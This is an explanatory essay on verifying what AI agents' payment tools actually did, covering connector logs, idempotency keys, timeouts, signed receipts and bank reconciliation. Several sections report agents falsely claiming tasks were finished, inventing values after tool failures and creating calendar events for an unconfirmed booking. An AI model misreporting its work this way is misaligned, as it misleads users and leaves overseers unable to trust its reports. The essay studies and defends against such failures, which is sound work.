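For invoice 118, the model issues a payment call with the supplier's account number and the amount, 1,840 euros. The connector can introduce errors when it translates the call into the bank's format. If the bank expects cents and the connector sends 1840, the supplier gets 18.40 euros.

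The request then leaves the company. The proxy at the edge of the virtual machine does not record it, because the connector contacts the bank from outside the virtual machine. To record what the connector sends, the company needs another proxy between the connector and the bank. The "boundary log" below is that proxy's log.

The bank replies, usually to confirm that it has accepted the instruction. It then debits the company's account, perhaps hours later. Finally, the money reaches the supplier's account or comes back because that account is closed.

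| Point | Who can record it | What an accurate record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's call | Harness, model provider | What the model asked for |
| Connector's translation | Connector | What the connector prepared to send |
| Request at the boundary | Proxy between connector and bank | What left the company, if the proxy can read it |
| Bank's reply | Connector, the same proxy, bank | What the bank answered at that moment |
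| Bank's changed state | Bank | That the bank debited the account, with the amount and payee |
| Money's arrival | Supplier and its bank | That the supplier has the money |

A record made at one point doesn't show what happened at later points. *Beyond Training* (2026), for instance, describes model providers signing tool calls so that a verifier can confirm which model issued a call and with what arguments. The signature on a payment call would still be valid if the connector never sent the payment.

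### What a seal adds to a connector's report

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by the action a, the response r, and the true state of the outside system before (S) and after (S′). They call a tool atomic if r faithfully describes the change from S to S′, and point out that most agent software assumes its tools are atomic.

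A recorder that logs the connector's report stores the report, r, and not the outside system's resulting state, S′. Sealing the log protects r but doesn't check it against S′, so a report of "paid, 1,840 euros" produces the same sealed log whether or not the bank paid. The log therefore supports the entry "the connector reported success at 10:02", but not "the agent paid invoice 118", which is accurate only if the bank paid.

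A connector can produce a false entry without anyone attacking it. Mansoor and colleagues note that a service may carry out only part of a compound action and still return the web's standard success code. A programmer may also have written the connector to record the bank's "accepted for processing" as "paid". An intruder in the connector could produce the same false entry on purpose.

| Error | Example | Record that can expose it |
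|---|---|---|
| Unreported effect | The connector makes a payment and reports nothing, or reports a failure | The bank's list of debits |
| Invented effect | The connector reports a payment that it never requested | The boundary log or the bank's list |
| Wrong amount or recipient | The supplier gets 18.40 euros, or a fraudster gets 1,840 | The bank's list, compared with the invoice |
| Duplicate | The connector reports one payment and the bank makes two | The bank's list |
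| Later reversal | The bank pays, and the money comes back the next day | A later list from the bank |

If a payment is later reversed, the connector's report was still true when it arrived. The log can stay accurate if each entry gives the status and its time, such as "debited on 3 March", and the recorder adds a new entry when the money comes back. Somebody has to keep checking the account for as long as the payment can be reversed.

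### Agents that falsely report success

The agent also makes a report when it tells its user that a task is finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied claims of completion that contradict the system's actual state. One test used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose databases show what the agent changed. Among agent designs that explicitly announce completion, false claims accounted for 75.8% of failures. Agents would read data, change nothing and then claim to be done. Language models used as judges missed many of these cases because they treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

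The way a connector reports a failure affects what the agent reports. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly marked the failure. Agents that were told of a failure reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut false reports about tenfold. An agent is therefore more likely to falsely report "paid" if the connector returns an empty reply when the bank is unreachable than if it returns an error.

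According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its models on false completion claims and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviours in coding work. An auditor can catch many false claims of success by comparing them with the agent's own tool records, but this comparison would not catch an agent that accurately repeats a connector's false report.

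An agent's false claim can also lead to real records in other systems. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that twice claimed to see a reservation page without having taken a snapshot of it. The agent then created two real Google Calendar events, with flight times and a "confirmed" status, and told its user that the booking was complete. Google's record is good evidence that the events exist, but the agent supplied the flight details in them. An auditor could mistake the events for independent confirmation of the booking because Google stores them.

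### After a timeout

Sometimes the connection to the bank breaks before a reply arrives, so the connector has no answer to report. The company then can't tell whether the payment went through, just as when Commey's broker crashes in the middle of a payment. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes an easier case in which the sender never managed to open a connection and can safely retry.

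Let a be the chance that the network loses the request, and b the chance that it loses the reply after the bank has paid. If the bank pays whenever the request arrives, then

P(paid | no reply) = (1 − a)b / (a + (1 − a)b)

With a and b both at 0.01, the result is 0.497, so an entry of either "failed" or "paid" would be false about half the time. The accurate entry is "outcome unknown", and an auditor should not count it as a misreport. The company still needs to resolve each such entry with the bank, partly because a dishonest connector could use this label to hide payments.

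*When AI Agents Commit* includes a state for a sender that has lost a reply. The sender must keep querying with the transaction's identifier until it gets a definite result. A timeout or a missing receipt never counts as evidence that the transaction failed.

One of the paper's lemmas, which resembles Zhao's proof about logs, explains why the connector can't solve this problem by guessing. Suppose two histories look identical to the connector and an action is right in only one of them. Any rule, even a random one, that has some chance of taking the action when it is right also has some chance of taking it when it is wrong. Here the action is to pay again, which is right if the network lost the request and wrong if it lost the reply. A connector that must never pay twice can therefore never send a second ordinary request.

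### Making a repeat harmless

An idempotency key, which is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request, avoids the dilemma. If the bank has already paid a request with this key, it returns its earlier answer and does nothing more. Otherwise it pays. The connector can therefore repeat the request with the same key without knowing whether the bank has already paid.

This works only if the repeat carries the same key. If the connector creates a new key for every call, and the model issues a new payment call after the harness reports a timeout, the bank cannot recognise the repeat. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time interval, so a retry in the next interval gets a different key. A key based on the supplier and invoice number would stay the same across retries.

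Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats any later use as a new request. Lead Bank's keys are valid for 48 hours. If a payment times out at 5 p.m. on Friday and the agent retries at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later, either company could process the payment twice. After a gap that long, the connector has to find out what happened to the first request before it sends another. Stripe also returns an error if a repeated request has different details, which would stop a connector from changing the amount under the same key.

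An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments if the bank handles keys correctly and the connector reuses the same key when it retries a request. The key doesn't prove to an auditor that the payment was made.

Mansoor and colleagues combined keys with a check of the outside system before each retry. They tested this with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent, in a simulator that injected timeouts, outdated reads, partial writes and conflicts. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each setting 25 times.

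| Task, at the highest fault level | Runs with a duplicate, careless retry | Runs with a duplicate, check before retry | Successful runs, careless retry | Successful runs, check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The comparison favored the new method, because the careless agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Checking didn't remove all duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that the check can read outdated information and so trigger a retry of an action that had already worked. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both.

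The invoice row also shows how a check can miss duplicates. The careless agent passed the success test in 96% of runs, even though it produced duplicates in 76%, because the test checked for a correct record but not for extra ones. If the invoice company checks only whether a payment for invoice 118 exists, the check will pass even if there are two. It should count all payments with that invoice number.

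### A receipt that commits with the effect

*When AI Agents Commit* offers a stronger guarantee for changes in a company's own database. A single database transaction writes the change, its receipt and any outgoing message, so either everything is saved or nothing is. Each transaction has a unique identifier, and a retry with the same identifier returns the existing receipt. Under the paper's assumptions, every committed change has exactly one receipt, and retries never repeat the change.

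For the invoice company, the change would be a row in its own ledger that orders a payment. The payment happens in the bank's database, which isn't part of the transaction. The design delivers the outgoing message at least once and relies on the receiver to ignore repeats. According to the paper, the local receipt does not commit a remote effect. The receipt therefore proves that the company ordered the payment, but not what the connector or the bank did afterwards.

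The trusted base includes the mediators that capture the agent's inputs and pass on its actions, the registries of permitted operations and policies, the gate that commits changes, and the database. It also includes issuers, outside parties that vouch for facts such as whether an approval is still valid. The proofs assume that mediators and issuers are honest, which is reasonable in a proof about changes that happen at the same time. But if an issuer signs a false statement that the fraudster's account belongs to the paper supplier, the signature is still valid, the gate commits the order, and the receipt matches the order.

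The designers ran 28 scenarios on a prototype, 100 times each, and report that it handled all of them as specified. In one scenario, the reply was lost after the commit, and the retry recovered the existing receipt. The scenarios did not include a genuine issuer signing a false statement.

One reported result is also wrong by the paper's own rules. An agent orders 60 units while existing commitments rise to 45 and the limit falls to 80. The order would bring the total to 105, which breaks the limit, and the paper uses these same numbers as an example of an order that the gate must reject. Yet the paper reports that the looser of the design's two modes admitted the order in every run, and counts this as correct. Either the prototype or its description contains an error, so the claim that no invalid change got through needs another check.

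### One report, two requests and a bank statement

Suppose the connector reports one €100 payment for invoice 121, but the boundary log shows two requests, each to pay the same supplier €100. Assume that the proxy can read the requests and records them correctly, and that the bank's statement correctly lists every debit up to its closing time.

Without the statement, we can't tell whether the company paid nothing, €100 or €200. Both logs could be correct, since the connector may count confirmed payments while the proxy counts requests.

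| Debits for invoice 121 on the statement | What the three records prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Two of €100 | The company paid twice, and the connector left out a payment | Whether the connector hid the payment or didn't know about it |
| One of €100 | The bank had made one payment by closing time, as reported | What happened to the other request |

The €200 statement proves an error but not a motive, because a connector that timed out, retried and reported only the confirmed attempt would leave the same records as one that concealed a payment. The idempotency keys in the boundary log can help locate the fault. If the two requests had different keys, whatever assigned the keys is at fault. If they had the same key and it had not expired, the bank should have ignored the second request.

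If the statement shows €100, the two requests are not evidence of a double payment. The bank may have recognised the second request as a repeat, refused one of the requests or never received one of them. It may also have accepted both and not yet booked the second, in which case the next statement will show €200. The company can find out by asking the bank for the status of each request.

The proof also depends on the proxy being able to read the traffic. Connections to a bank are encrypted, so an ordinary proxy would record only two connections to the bank's address, though one could have been a payment and the other a balance check.

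Comparing totals is a weaker check than comparing individual payments. If the connector reports a €100 payment that never happened and omits a real one for €100, its total still equals the bank's. The company has to match each entry to the bank's records by invoice number, amount and payee.

### Why the check belongs at the bank

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that many functions can be carried out completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system, so more checks along the way can't replace one at the end. Their examples include suppressing duplicate messages and acknowledging delivery, the two functions that a payment connector most needs.

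Saltzer and colleagues illustrate the argument with a file that one computer sends to another. A disk, a network link or a machine in between could corrupt it. Even if every link checks its own transmission, the file may be damaged when the receiving computer writes it to disk. The two computers therefore have to compare the finished copy with the original, and that comparison makes the checks on each link unnecessary for correctness. Saltzer and colleagues justify those checks only as a way to improve performance, because catching an error early can avoid resending the whole file.

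The same reasoning applies to the invoice company. A check at the connector can't detect a mistake the bank makes later, but comparing the invoice with the bank's ledger covers every step up to that ledger. The boundary log is still worth keeping because it can reveal a double request within seconds and help locate a fault that the comparison has found. Saltzer and colleagues were mainly concerned with accidental faults, but deliberate misreporting strengthens their case, since an intruder in the connector can make every intermediate check that relies on it pass.

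The argument requires choosing the end points carefully, according to a passage from the paper that Witchel (2025) quotes in his lecture slides. The end point is the bank's ledger if the company claims only that its bank debited the account, but it is the supplier's account if the company claims that the supplier has been paid.

### Who signs the receipt

A signed receipt can give the company evidence from an end point, but its value depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model can't use. If the model invents a call, there is no receipt for it. But the company that runs the harness has the key, so it could produce a receipt for a payment that never took place.

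*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing to a separate proxy between the agent and its tools. Its receipts record separately whether a call ran and whether it succeeded, which is useful when a tool runs and then fails. But the proxy gets the outcome from the tool, so if the payment connector falsely reported success, the proxy's signature on that result would still be valid.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that its audit log "guarantees non-repudiation for every action within the system". The paper proposes the Secure Model Context Protocol, a secure version of the standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools. The secure version adds verified identities for users, agents and tools, a policy check on each call, and signed audit entries.

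Non-repudiation means that someone who has signed a statement can't credibly deny it later. In the protocol, the tool service or a security gateway signs the response to each call. The connector is the tool service here, because it receives the agent's request and has it carried out. Its signature would let the invoice company prove that the connector had reported a payment of 1,840 euros. That would help in a dispute with the connector's supplier, but it would not show that the bank had paid.

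In the paper's example, an agent asks for sales figures, and the tool service signs a response saying that sales rose 12.4% from the previous quarter. The response contains the revenue for three months of the current quarter but nothing for the previous one, so a reader can't check the percentage. The tool service also signs the matching audit entry, which repeats the same figure. Comparing the two shows only that the service reported the same figure twice, not that the figure is correct.

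"Every action" is also too strong. If a connector makes a second payment and creates no response for it, there is no signed record of that payment. Hou and colleagues support their design with a worked example and a table that matches risks to controls, but neither tests a dishonest tool service. A defensible claim is that the signer can't deny the responses it signed, provided its key was safe.

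In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. In the proposed protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then signs a receipt with the time, the result and hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

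Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and finds that none includes a signature from the receiving service. Signet seems to be an exception, since he also describes its tool servers as signing responses with their own keys. Creating a Sello receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log. But services have no reason to take part, and Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero.

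The invoice company would also have to make sure that the bank signs the receipt, rather than the payment connector. Figuera counts tool servers among the receiving services, so if the agent presents its token to the connector, the connector signs, and the receipt is again the connector's own report. Even a receipt signed by the bank contains only a hash of the request, so the company needs an exact copy of the request to confirm the amount.

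A set of valid receipts may still be incomplete. Figuera points out that the operator of the public log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. A service can also cooperate with the agent's operator to sign something false, or sign a second receipt for an old event. If the agent acts through a service that issues no receipts, the owner will find no record of that action in the log.

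### Four remedies compared

The company can improve its evidence in four ways, each of which adds something to the trusted base.

| Remedy | What it adds to the trusted base | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that reads encrypted traffic | The proxy, its keys and its log | What the connector sent and what the bank replied | Anything the bank does after replying |
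| Receipts signed by the bank | The bank's signing system and key, and the source of its public key | What the bank confirmed, whatever the connector reports | Payments without a receipt, later reversals |
| Read-back through a separate path | The program that asks, its credential and the bank's query service | The state of the account when the bank answers | Changes that are not yet visible or come later |
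| Reconciliation with the bank's statement | The bank's records, the delivery of the statement and the matching process | Every debit in the period, including payments nobody reported | Problems that arise after the statement closes |

Reading encrypted traffic carries the greatest risk. The connector has to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the bank's, so that the proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again. The proxy therefore handles the bank credentials in readable form. Although the company added the proxy to gather evidence, an intruder who took it over could steal the credentials or change the payee on a payment.

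Signed receipts avoid this problem because the connector can carry a receipt but can't alter it. This removes the connector from the trusted base for whatever the receipt confirms. But the company can't introduce receipts alone, because the bank has to issue them.

A read-back needs less cooperation. A small program queries the bank for recent payments, using a connection that bypasses the connector and a credential that can only read. The separate connection keeps a faulty or malicious connector from supplying a false answer, and the read-only credential keeps an intruder in the program from making payments. The program should treat "not found" as provisional for a while, because a payment may take time to appear.

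Reconciliation is the slowest remedy but covers the most. A read-back for invoice 118 would miss a payment for an invoice that the agent never mentioned, but the bank statement lists every debit, including any made with stolen credentials. The finance department should get the statement directly from the bank, because if the connector downloads it, the company is again relying on the connector.

The company could combine these remedies by reading back each payment within minutes, reconciling the full statement every day, and using idempotency keys to make retries safe in the meantime. The claim that the log contains every payment from the account would then depend on the bank, the two checking processes and the people who act on their findings. The connector could still make a wrong payment, but it could no longer keep that payment out of the company's records by itself.

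None of this proves that the money reached the supplier. The bank can confirm that it sent 1,840 euros to an account, but the company has to ask the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the invoice, whether the account is theirs and the money arrived. An unpaid supplier will probably complain without being asked, but one who has received the same payment twice may not mention it.
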